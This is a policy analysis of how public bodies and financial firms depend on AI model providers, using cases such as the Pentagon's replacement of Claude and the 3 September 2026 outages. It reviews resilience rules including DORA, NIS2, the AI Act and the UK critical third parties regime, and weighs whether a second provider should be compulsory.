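The fire left South Korea's disease control agency without the system through which doctors and laboratories report infections. The agency used its telephone hotline to take reports of the most dangerous diseases. Within 24 hours it also had online forms where local health centres could enter cases of other diseases, which clinics phoned or faxed in. When the main system returned after 32 days, the agency compared the two sets of records for the main groups of diseases. The forms had captured 3,913 cases, about 95% of the 4,098 that the official records eventually showed.

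In Shelby's terms, disease reporting was degradable. Doctors at clinics still knew what to report, and regional staff could check doubtful entries by telephone. The agency also ran its forms on commercial services from Naver and Google instead of in the government's own data centre. The comparison covers only totals, so it can't show whether reports arrived more slowly or whether any delay made an outbreak grow.

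Clinics could run without much of the AI they use today. If a program that drafts notes from recorded consultations stops working, the doctor can write the notes but will see fewer patients. The 2024 CrowdStrike failure affected hospitals more seriously because it took down records and monitoring equipment. An AI tool inside such equipment could be much harder to replace than a note-taking program, and a count of hospitals that use AI would not distinguish between the two.

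Emergency call centres use AI to transcribe calls, translate them and answer non-emergency lines. During the CrowdStrike outage, dispatchers in Phoenix and Portland carried on without their computer system, which suggests that dispatch can continue at a reduced level for some hours if enough trained people are on duty. Translation would probably fail sooner. Dispatchers can write down addresses on paper, but they would need interpreters on call for languages they don't speak. If a centre had ended its interpreting contract because AI was cheaper, some callers would have no fallback.

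### Benefits and tax

Benefits and tax offices handle large volumes of work to fixed deadlines, so their ability to run without AI depends more on how many staff they have than on whether anyone remembers the procedure. The US Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office inside the agency. That August, the news site Nextgov reported that the Trump administration hoped AI could make up for staff losses across the government.

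Neither fact shows that the tax service now depends on AI. The government cut those jobs for other reasons, and a tax agency with fewer people may simply answer fewer calls. But if an agency does use AI to cover for staff who have left, it can't fall back on those staff when the AI fails. An outage during the filing season would leave the remaining employees to do the AI's work as well as their own. Whether they could cope depends on how much of a normal day's work they could finish without AI, which can't be worked out from the number of AI tools or jobs.

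### Finance

Finance has better data than most sectors because regulators survey firms regularly. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them answered the full set of questions.

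| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems that third parties supply | 33% | 39% |
| Share of AI systems that firms rate as high materiality | 16% | 7% |
| Share of those high-materiality systems that third parties supply | 35% | 53% |

The last two rows come from *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Outside suppliers now provide more than half of high-materiality systems, the ones that firms consider most important. That is well above their share of all systems, so firms are not limiting bought-in AI to minor tasks.

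Although the share of high-materiality systems fell from 16% to 7%, Wraight notes that their absolute number went up, so the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled. The number of high-materiality systems from third parties must have risen by at least 50%. Some of this growth may come from a change in who answered, and the regulators caution against direct comparisons between the surveys. Use is also very uneven. Almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, and the ten heaviest users had 43% of the total.

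Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of the third-party AI they use, compared with 77% for systems they had built, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A firm that doesn't understand how a bought system reaches its answers will find it harder to check a substitute or write rules to replace it. It may also not learn when the supplier changes the system. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record concern about firms' limited control over suppliers' updates, which can degrade a system without any obvious sign.

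These figures measure importance and ownership, which are closer to dependence than a count of uses is, but they don't show which of Shelby's classes a system belongs to. A bank that rates a fraud model as highly material might have a second one running beside it, or it might have nothing else. According to Wraight, 40% of firms see dependence on critical outside suppliers as a high or severe concern today, and 63% expect it to be one within one to three years.

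Switching AI providers may also become harder as firms build models into agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with other software, according to participants in Bank of England discussions (Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (2026)). A firm replacing a model that only answers questions has to check the new model's answers. If the model also updates accounts and sends messages, the firm has to check those actions too, including what the new model does when one fails halfway.

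### Losing a supplier by decision: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The failures described so far in this section had physical or technical causes, but in February 2026 the US Defense Department lost a model provider through a dispute over contract terms. By then, Anthropic's Claude was deeply embedded in the systems of the department and its contractors. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department insisted on being free to use the software for "all lawful purposes".

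When talks with Anthropic broke down, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. The government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

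| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The government labels Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 8 June | The Pentagon is still testing replacements for Claude on classified systems |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California strikes down the blacklisting |
| 31 August | Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini on GenAI.mil, the military's AI portal |
| 10 September | About 90% of the classified work has moved to other models |
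| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington lets the Pentagon go on removing Claude |

The June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which names OpenAI, Google and xAI as the candidates. Vincent (2026) reported the August additions in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the 90% figure. He said that work on Maven, a military system built by Palantir, had moved months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of September. On that schedule, the replacement would take about seven months.

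#### What the courts changed

The government had applied the supply chain label under two laws, so the case went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She permanently blocked the measures before her, including the orders that reached beyond the Pentagon's own purchases, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

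The appeals court in Washington considered the other law and ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar it from Defense Department work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

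Neither court ordered the Pentagon to take Claude back, so the rulings did little for the military users who had to change models. They mattered more for others affected by the original orders, such as a contractor that used Claude for civilian customers. A public body that plans for the loss of a supplier can't assume a court will restore the service in time, even if the supplier wins.

#### What replacement showed

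The case shows that the world's largest military could replace one advanced model with another, but that doing so took months. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute, and it now uses several. He added that people working with Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael was in charge of the change, so he had reasons to describe it favorably, and he offered no test results.

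The Pentagon also had advantages that the benefits office would lack. It chose to leave, so it could keep Claude running in some systems while it tested alternatives. Several rivals wanted the work, and the department had the staff and money to adapt to them.

A provider or another government body can remove a model with much less warning. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Any office that had built its prompts around Fable 5 had to change models. Access to the same model through a different cloud gives no protection against such an order. Using a model from a second company might, if the order does not cover that model too, and an open-weight model on the office's own server is harder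 to switch off.

### Could staff simply take over?

Many officials would say that this overstates the danger, because most AI in public service only assists people. Good evidence from British finance supports their view. Among the firms that answered the regulators' full survey, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive actions such as making payments or approving outcomes for customers.

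The military's AI portal, GenAI.mil, is a similar case. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, but that doesn't necessarily mean heavy dependence. One official told Vincent that the portal had no API and could not work inside an email inbox, so work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home could take four hours on government systems. Staff who use a chatbot in a separate window can keep working without it. Most outages also last only hours, and generative AI is so recent that most experienced staff learned their jobs without it.

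A weakness of this argument is that it treats autonomy and dependence as the same thing. In the benefits office, the AI only summarises, and a caseworker reads each summary and makes every decision. The work in the office with ten caseworkers still collapses without the summaries. Losing an agent that pays small refunds on its own might matter much less if staff could pay them the next week. The 2% figure is therefore good evidence of how much firms trust AI to act alone, but weak evidence of how they would manage without it.

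Skills can also fade faster than people expect. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tools and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomized trial, and other changes at the centres, such as heavier workloads, might explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it appeared within months and in experienced specialists.

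Finding growths is a skill of perception, and the skill of reading case files may not fade in the same way. Financial firms do worry about losing skills, though. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary of a global survey by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists "collective forgetting" among the main risks, meaning that people no longer remember how to step in manually. This is a fear respondents reported, not a measured loss of skill.

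Staffing is probably the more urgent concern, because an agency can lose people in a month but needs much longer to train replacements. Even an office that keeps the same number of staff can end up with fewer who could work without AI, since a caseworker who joined last year and has only worked from AI summaries has no earlier skill to recover.

On this evidence, the officials are probably right about most public uses today, as long as an outage lasts only hours and enough staff remain. Their argument is weakest where an agency has used AI to cover for people who left, or has switched off the system that the AI replaced. Agencies can test whether they could cope with an outage with little effort. The benefits office, for example, could turn off its summaries one morning each quarter, without telling caseworkers the date in advance, and count how many files they finish.

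## What regulators require and have proposed on redundancy

Few laws require a benefits office to test itself by switching off its AI for a morning. Financial regulators have gone furthest. Banks in Britain and the EU must plan to keep their important services running if a supplier fails, and British regulators now oversee some suppliers directly. None of the main rules in Britain, the EU, the United States, Australia or South Korea requires anyone to keep a second AI model provider.

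| Demand | Main rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a service within a set limit of disruption | UK operational resilience rules; Australia's CPS 230 | In force |
| Manage suppliers and plan an exit | EU's DORA, Articles 28 and 29; US guidance on buying AI | In force for EU finance; guidance for US agencies |
| Hold backup capacity | DORA, Article 12; US federal security controls | In force, but one company can supply both the service and the backup |
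| Make AI systems robust, possibly through redundancy | EU AI Act, Article 15 | Negotiators agreed to delay it to December 2027 or later |
| Submit to oversight as a supplier | UK critical third parties regime; DORA's list | In force, without OpenAI or Anthropic |

### Keeping the service going

A British bank must identify its important business services, such as making payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. It must also list the people, systems and suppliers that each service needs. The Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook requires the bank to "remain within its impact tolerance for each important business service" during a severe but plausible disruption. The rules took effect in March 2022 and gave firms until March 2025 to show they could meet this standard. They also cover insurers, payment companies and the largest investment firms.

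Suppose a bank uses an AI model to screen payments for fraud and has decided that customers can bear a one-day delay. It must then test what would happen if the model were unavailable for, say, two days. It could pass the test with a second provider, an older rules engine or enough trained staff. The rules therefore require redundancy only where the bank has no other way to stay within its limit. Banks also set their own limits, so a bank that chose three days might need no backup, although supervisors can challenge the choice.

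The Australian financial regulator APRA has applied its standard CPS 230 to banks, insurers and pension funds since July 2025. For each critical operation, a firm must set the longest interruption it will tolerate, the most data it can lose, and the minimum level of service during a disruption. The minimum level of service suits AI inference well, because a service often degrades before it stops. A firm that breaches one of these limits must tell APRA within 24 hours.

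Public bodies have weaker duties. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, hospitals and emergency services to maintain plans so that each is "able to continue to perform" its functions in an emergency, as far as is reasonably practicable. The Act does not list the national department that pays most benefits. An emergency must threaten serious damage, for example to human welfare, so a three-hour AI outage would rarely qualify.

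The EU's NIS2 directive, its general cybersecurity law, covers central government, hospitals, energy companies and banks. Article 21 requires "business continuity, such as backup management and disaster recovery" and requires organizations to address the security of their direct suppliers. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, and many were late. A benefits agency could comply by backing up its records and restoring its software elsewhere, without checking whether its staff could read 400 files a day if its AI system failed.

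### Managing the supplier

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information and communication technology under DORA. The firm must therefore include it in its risk management, testing and supplier controls, as it would a database.

Article 28 of DORA requires an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. A firm must "identify alternative solutions and develop transition plans" for moving the work to another supplier or back in-house. It must test those plans sufficiently and allow for a supplier's failure or a decline in quality, which would include silent degradation. An exit plan can allow months for the move, so a bank with a sound six-month plan for leaving OpenAI would comply with this part of the law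 but have nothing to switch to during a three-hour outage. DORA covers short outages through separate duties on business continuity.

Article 29 of DORA deals with concentration risk, which arises when organisations rely on the same few suppliers. Before signing a contract for a critical function, a firm must consider whether the supplier is "not easily substitutable" and whether the firm already depends on it, or on closely connected companies, for other critical work. It must then "weigh the benefits and costs of alternative solutions", such as using different suppliers. A bank may therefore keep a single model provider if it concludes that a second would cost too much. EU lawmakers deliberately avoided a stricter rule because, according to DORA's preamble, "rigid caps or strict limitations" on dependence might hinder business and restrict firms' freedom of contract.

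The article also requires firms to consider long chains of subcontractors, which hide the shared sites. But Article 30 only requires contracts to name "the regions or countries" where the supplier provides the service and processes data. If a bank's two AI providers both rented space near Memphis, both contracts could accurately list the location as "United States". The bank could ask for the building's name, but a model provider that is short of chips has little reason to agree.

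Another EU law, the Data Act, has made it easier to leave a cloud provider since September 2025, and will ban switching charges from January 2027. It lowers the cost of moving data and settings, but customers still have to retest their prompts on a different model.

In the United States, April 2025 guidance from the White House budget office tells federal agencies to avoid "costly dependencies on a single vendor" when they buy AI. It also tells them to seek contract terms on data portability and the transfer of knowledge to a successor. The companion guidance on using AI calls for an appropriate fail-safe in high-impact uses where practicable. Neither document requires a second model on standby. The Pentagon's reliance on Claude shows that guidance against lock-in achieves little if an agency has already built its systems around one supplier.

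British financial firms will have to tell regulators more about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting* (2026) describes final rules from 18 March that create one system for reporting disruptions and important supplier arrangements to the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. About 90% of the firms that only the FCA regulates will file a simpler type of incident report. The supplier reports will let regulators see how many firms name the same AI company, which a single bank cannot see. Regulators will still not see which data centres the AI companies share, unless firms learn this and report it.

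### Requiring an actual backup

A few laws require spare equipment. DORA's Article 12 requires all but the smallest financial firms to "maintain redundant ICT capacities" adequate for their business needs. Central securities depositories, the institutions that record who owns shares and bonds, face a stricter rule. They must have a second processing site far enough from the first that it "bears a distinct risk profile". The general rule does not specify where the redundant capacity should be or who should own it, so a bank could argue that several zones at one cloud company are enough.

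American federal agencies must follow a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For systems whose failure would do moderate or serious harm, the catalogue requires an alternate processing site, sufficiently separated from the main one "to reduce susceptibility to the same threats". Agreements for that site must include "priority-of-service provisions". The separation requirement covers AI backups that share a building with the main system, and the priority requirement covers a rush for spare chips.

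The controls also apply to cloud companies that want federal business, through a government approval programme called FedRAMP. The controls don't require the alternate site to belong to a different company or run a different model. Two sites can satisfy the rule on separation and still fail together if they receive the same faulty configuration at the same time.

In the EU, a 2024 regulation under NIS2 requires cloud companies, data-centre operators and several other kinds of digital business to have at least partial redundancy in their systems, facilities and staff. It does not name companies that sell access to AI models. Whether they count as cloud providers depends on whether an API to a hosted model gives customers access to a shared pool of computing, and lawyers could reasonably argue either side.

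South Korea passed its rules after a fire in October 2022 at a data centre near Seoul stopped KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, for days. Since July 2023, the largest data centres and online services have had to submit disaster plans to the government, covering measures such as backup power and keeping copies of servers and networks in separate places. The rules apply to online services with at least 10 million daily users in the country, or 2% of its internet traffic, so a popular chatbot could qualify even though the law was not written for AI. Lawmakers aimed the rules at private companies, and when the government's own data centre in Daejeon burned three years after the 2022 fire, few of its servers had instant recovery.

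#### The AI Act's redundancy clause

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which can include backup or fail-safe plans, but developers can choose other methods. A developer could interpret the clause as covering lost sensor data or a crashed program, but not the loss of the company that supplies the model.

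The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. A program that only summarises files might be exempt, because the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. But it does not exempt systems that profile people, meaning they automatically evaluate people's personal circumstances or behaviour. A summary tool that also flagged claimants as likely to be overpaid could therefore come under Article 15.

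The AI Act article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. Shelby reports that EU negotiators provisionally agreed on 7 May to postpone the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The agreement still needed formal adoption when Shelby wrote in July. DORA and the British resilience rules were already in force, so Shelby warns financial firms not to wait for the AI Act's timetable.

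### Overseeing the suppliers

A bank can leave a cloud company that refuses to answer its questions, but hundreds of banks that depend on the same company cannot all leave at once. Britain's response is the critical third parties regime, which puts a supplier under direct oversight if its failure could disrupt the whole financial sector. The section of the Financial Services and Markets Act headed *Critical third parties* allows HM Treasury, the finance ministry, to designate a supplier only if disruption "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system", so being widely used by banks is not enough on its own.

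Parliament created the power to regulate critical third parties in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025. They apply only to suppliers that HM Treasury has designated, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026), and for eighteen months it designated none. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* then named the British or European companies through which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud services, effective 13 July 2026.

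The four companies must identify and manage risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The rules also require each company to set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for those services, much as banks set impact tolerances. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* describes the rules as setting outcomes. They do not specify an amount of spare capacity, so Google could meet them with enough idle AI chips or with a good plan for deciding whose work to slow down.

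Banks keep all their own duties. Designation differs from authorisation, the licence a bank needs to operate, and covers only the services that matter to the financial system. A hospital that buys the same Amazon service might benefit from any improvements, but the regime gives it no right to be told about an incident.

#### The companies added in November

*Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports a second group of five designations on 17 November. The other three companies are Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which provide payment and trading technology. The report is probably right because it includes statements from the companies, though the FCA's list had only the four cloud companies as of July.

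Neither group includes OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX. The regime still covers part of the AI supply chain, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude and other models, and Google also sells its own. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's marketplace might benefit from Amazon's duties if the regulators counted that marketplace among Amazon's systemic services, but a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic would not, even if its requests ran in the same Amazon building.

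HM Treasury could still add a model provider to its list of critical third parties, because the law sets no limit on numbers, although the government expects the list to stay short. The process usually begins with a regulator's recommendation and takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. A designation process that began in December 2026 would therefore take effect around mid-2027.

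The regulators are also deciding who should pay for overseeing cloud providers. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that they asked for views by 19 January 2027 on charging principles, the income on which to base fees, and how to calculate them. They want income figures from the designated companies and from others that think they may be designated next, which could give them an early estimate of how much British finance spends with AI companies. In an earlier consultation, suppliers asked for lower compliance costs, while banks wanted suppliers to share more information and take more responsibility.

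#### The EU's longer list

DORA has its own oversight of critical suppliers. In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities published a first list of 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the data-centre operators Equinix and Digital Realty. The list included no independent model provider. Supervisors can inspect the listed companies, make recommendations and fine those that withhold information. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using a supplier that ignores the recommendations.

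The EU's regime includes data-centre companies, so it is better suited than Britain's to finding shared buildings. But *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that supervisors' control over cloud companies could still be limited, because some of the listed companies are European subsidiaries. A software fault or power failure at an American parent company can stop a service that its European subsidiary sells. British and EU regulators have signed an information-sharing agreement, which helps with suppliers on both lists.

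#### Data centres and critical infrastructure

Britain designated data centres as critical infrastructure in September 2024, which brought government support and advice but no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would require data centres above a certain size to manage risks to their services and report serious incidents. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services such as hospitals. The bill had not become law when Shelby wrote in July 2026. If it becomes law in that form, it would be the most direct way for Britain to regulate AI companies that serve public bodies, because the Treasury's power covers only finance.

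The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, but AI is not a sector of its own. Designation mostly brings a lead federal agency, shared intelligence and voluntary plans. Adding AI to the list, as some lobbyists want, would therefore not create a duty to hold spare chips unless Congress or a regulator imposed one.

### Why no AI company is on the lists

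In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee argued in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* that regulators' "wait-and-see" approach exposed the public and the financial system to serious harm. It recommended AI-specific stress tests and called on HM Treasury to designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of 2026.

HM Treasury replied that existing rules already require firms to manage technology risks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The minister, Lucy Rigby, said officials were gathering evidence and that she expected to make the first decisions in 2026. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was "perplexed at the apparent inertia" and complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain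 vulnerable".

The Bank of England rejected the criticism that it was waiting to act on AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Hillier, deputy governor Breeden (2026) pointed to the Bank's surveys, its meetings with firms and its plans to include AI scenarios in operational tests. Breeden confirmed that HM Treasury could designate an AI provider if its failure would threaten financial stability. The letter also gives the best reason why the Treasury had not done so. In April the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, judged that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk. The committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly.

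By the end of November HM Treasury had met the cloud part of the committee's recommendation. The case for the AI part has become stronger. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, finds that advances in AI are deepening the financial system's connections through "common technologies and providers". UK Finance, the banks' trade association, notes that the Bank's committee now lists frontier AI companies among the common dependencies, alongside telecoms and energy, and that a precautionary shutdown at one supplier could disrupt many firms at once. The Bank expects important suppliers to be resilient even if HM Treasury has not designated them.

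The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among companies and public authorities. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that ECB researchers found banks can share a risk even when they use the same AI technology for different tasks.

The test for designation is still hard for a model provider to meet. A three-hour outage would delay some payments checks and customer replies, and firms have given very few AI agents broad autonomy, so leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic was defensible in 2026. But regulators' special powers to demand information apply to designated suppliers. Regulators will therefore find it hardest to learn which AI companies share a building while dependence is growing, which is when a warning would be easiest to act on.

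### Trustworthy systems and surviving services

Shelby attributes these gaps to two separate bodies of law that developed in parallel. The EU's AI Act, a certifiable management standard and a voluntary American framework address whether an AI system is trustworthy, meaning accurate, fair, transparent and under proper human oversight. Resilience laws assume that systems fail and address whether the service continues. A model can therefore meet every trustworthiness requirement even if a bank that relies on it has no way to operate without it.

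The same division exists within firms. Model specialists and AI ethics committees usually handle trustworthiness, while operations managers handle resilience, and Shelby finds that the two groups rarely share a register. The specialists may test a fraud model for bias every quarter without telling the operations team that payments now depend on it. Shelby recommends adding AI to firms' existing resilience registers.

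Most resilience rules measure failure in hours, so they can miss a service that keeps running but makes wrong decisions. Shelby gives the example of a credit model that becomes less accurate as a lender moves into a new group of customers. Every application gets a score on time, so the service never breaches its tolerance, even as wrong decisions accumulate. Australia's minimum service levels and DORA's treatment of declining quality come closer to covering this problem.

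Shelby slightly overstates the distinction, because Article 15 of the AI Act mentions backup plans and DORA covers quality. But the main point holds up well, because a firm could not learn from any rule on trustworthiness how long it can manage without a model.

Shelby writes about finance, where both bodies of law apply, but public services are less fully covered. From December 2027, a European benefits agency that used AI to assess claims would have duties under the AI Act on accuracy, records and human oversight. It would not need exit plans like those DORA requires, and its main resilience obligation would be NIS2's general duty of continuity. The agency could therefore meet its AI Act duties without ever having to show that it could pay claimants if the AI system were unavailable.

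### Should a second provider be compulsory?

Offices have too little reason to buy a backup voluntarily. If summaries stop for a day, most of the harm falls on claimants, while the office pays for all of the second contract, security review and regular tests. Waiting until the backup is needed is also too late, since the Pentagon, with every advantage, took months to replace one model. A legal duty would make managers spend the money before an outage, and because it would apply to every office, none would look extravagant for doing so.

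The simplest rule would require every public body and bank to keep a second model provider ready. This is much more expensive than it sounds because chips are scarce. Suppose three providers serve 60, 20 and 20 units of demand, and the law guarantees every customer full service if any one of them fails. The two small providers would together need enough chips to serve all 100 units if the largest failed. The largest would still need 60 units of capacity for its own customers, so the industry would need 160, which is 60% more than it uses. Five equal providers would need only 125 in total. A second-provider rule therefore costs most in a concentrated market, where people most want one.

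Without those extra chips, the rule would give customers contracts without the capacity to fulfill them, and most of their backup plans would fail at the same time. The rule could even strengthen the largest companies, because a cautious office would choose its backup from the two or three companies that other offices had already approved.

Failover software also introduces faults, such as the mixed-up conversations in Pandey and Singh's test. A second provider means another company with access to claimants' files, another set of credentials that could be stolen and another model whose updates someone has to check. An office with two technicians might be more likely to suffer from a badly maintained failover system than from the outages it is meant to cover.

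The duty might also not ensure independence. Under a rule that counts providers, Anthropic and Google would qualify as a pair, although both rent from SpaceX. To prevent this, a law would have to describe independence, as the American controls do with separation from "the same threats" and DORA does for securities depositories. Regulators could enforce such a law only if the model providers gave them a list of sites to compare.

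The technology industry would rather see more competition among suppliers than new requirements. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) describes a paper that techUK, the industry's British trade association, published in November 2026 on how more choice among AI and cloud suppliers could help financial firms. Easier switching would lower the cost of a backup. But it would add little spare capacity, because suppliers compete on price and speed and earn nothing from chips kept idle in case a rival fails.

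A duty limited to services that cannot wait, such as hospitals, emergency calls and urgent payments, would avoid most of these costs. Suppose these services make up a tenth of demand. If the largest provider in the example failed, only 6 of its 60 units would need to move to another provider that day. The two small providers could make room by delaying 6 of their own 36 units of less urgent work, without any new chips. This requires an agreed order of priority, which American telephone law has had for decades. Under the Telecommunications Service Priority programme, carriers must restore the lines of enrolled hospitals, emergency centres and government offices before those of other customers. None of the rules on AI or cloud computing described above gives hospitals similar priority for inference.

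Most public bodies would do better to follow the British approach to banks, in which an organisation sets a limit on disruption and shows by testing that its service can stay within it. An office with plenty of caseworkers could do this with a morning of manual work, and would have no reason to buy a second model. One that had cut its staff would probably need another provider or a local model, and would learn this from the test rather than from an outage. However, organisations choose their own limits, and their tests can make them look better prepared than they are. A regulator could address both problems by setting the limit for the most important services and choosing the date of the test.

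### Applying the rules to 3 September 2026

The outages of 3 September happened after the first British designations took effect and more than a year and a half after DORA began to apply, so they are a fair test of how much the current rules would have required.

| Organisation | Rule | Duty that morning |
|---|---|---|
| British bank using Claude | Operational resilience rules | Stay within its own impact tolerance |
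| EU bank using Claude for a critical function | DORA incident reporting | Report to its supervisor if the outage counted as major |
| US bank's AI supplier | Bank incident notification rule | Warn the bank if disruption was likely to last four hours or more |
| US federal agency | Contingency controls | Follow its plan, including use of an alternate site |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | UK critical third parties regime | None, unless their own systemic services failed |
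| Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX | UK critical third parties regime | None |

Claude's errors lasted just under three hours, so a British bank with an impact tolerance of one day would have stayed well within it even if its AI had stopped completely. The bank would also have had no duty to inform the public.

DORA's reporting thresholds are tighter. More than two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function meets one of the thresholds for a major incident. An outage that doesn't involve a hacker generally must also meet a second, such as affecting more than 10% of the clients who use the service. A bank that relied on Opus 5 to answer customers might have met both. It would then have had to notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. OpenAI's routing error was too short to meet the downtime threshold.

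DORA would require the bank's contract to oblige Anthropic to help with the incident. The bank would learn whatever Anthropic chose to say about its "infrastructure issue", but the contract rules would not guarantee that it learned the name of the site, the supplier or the reason for the power failure.

If Anthropic counted as a cloud provider under NIS2, it might have had to report too. The EU's reporting thresholds include service being limited for more than an hour for over 5% of a provider's EU users or a million of them, whichever is fewer. The provider would have to send a national authority a first warning within 24 hours and a final report within about a month. The authority could inform the public but would not have to.

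The American rule depends even more on timing. It covers suppliers of certain services to banks, and it is uncertain whether a model API counts. Grok and Claude were each down for less than four hours, so a covered supplier would have had to send a warning only if it thought during the outage that the disruption would probably last longer. SpaceX had been a public company since June, but the American stock-market rule on reporting material cyber incidents covers unauthorised events such as hacking, not damage to a power line.

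The benefits office would have had the fewest rights. In Britain, it would not have been a financial firm, so no supplier would have had to send it a report and no regulator would have checked whether its caseworkers coped. An American federal office would have had a contingency plan and an alternate site for its own systems, but the plan might have covered the database and not the model.

If HM Treasury had designated Anthropic before September, the company would have had to send incident reports to the three British regulators and the financial firms the failure affected, and to show that it managed its dependence on suppliers such as SpaceX. The regulators could then have compared its account with that of Google, which was already under oversight and also rented from SpaceX. They could have asked how much of each company's British work ran in Memphis that morning.
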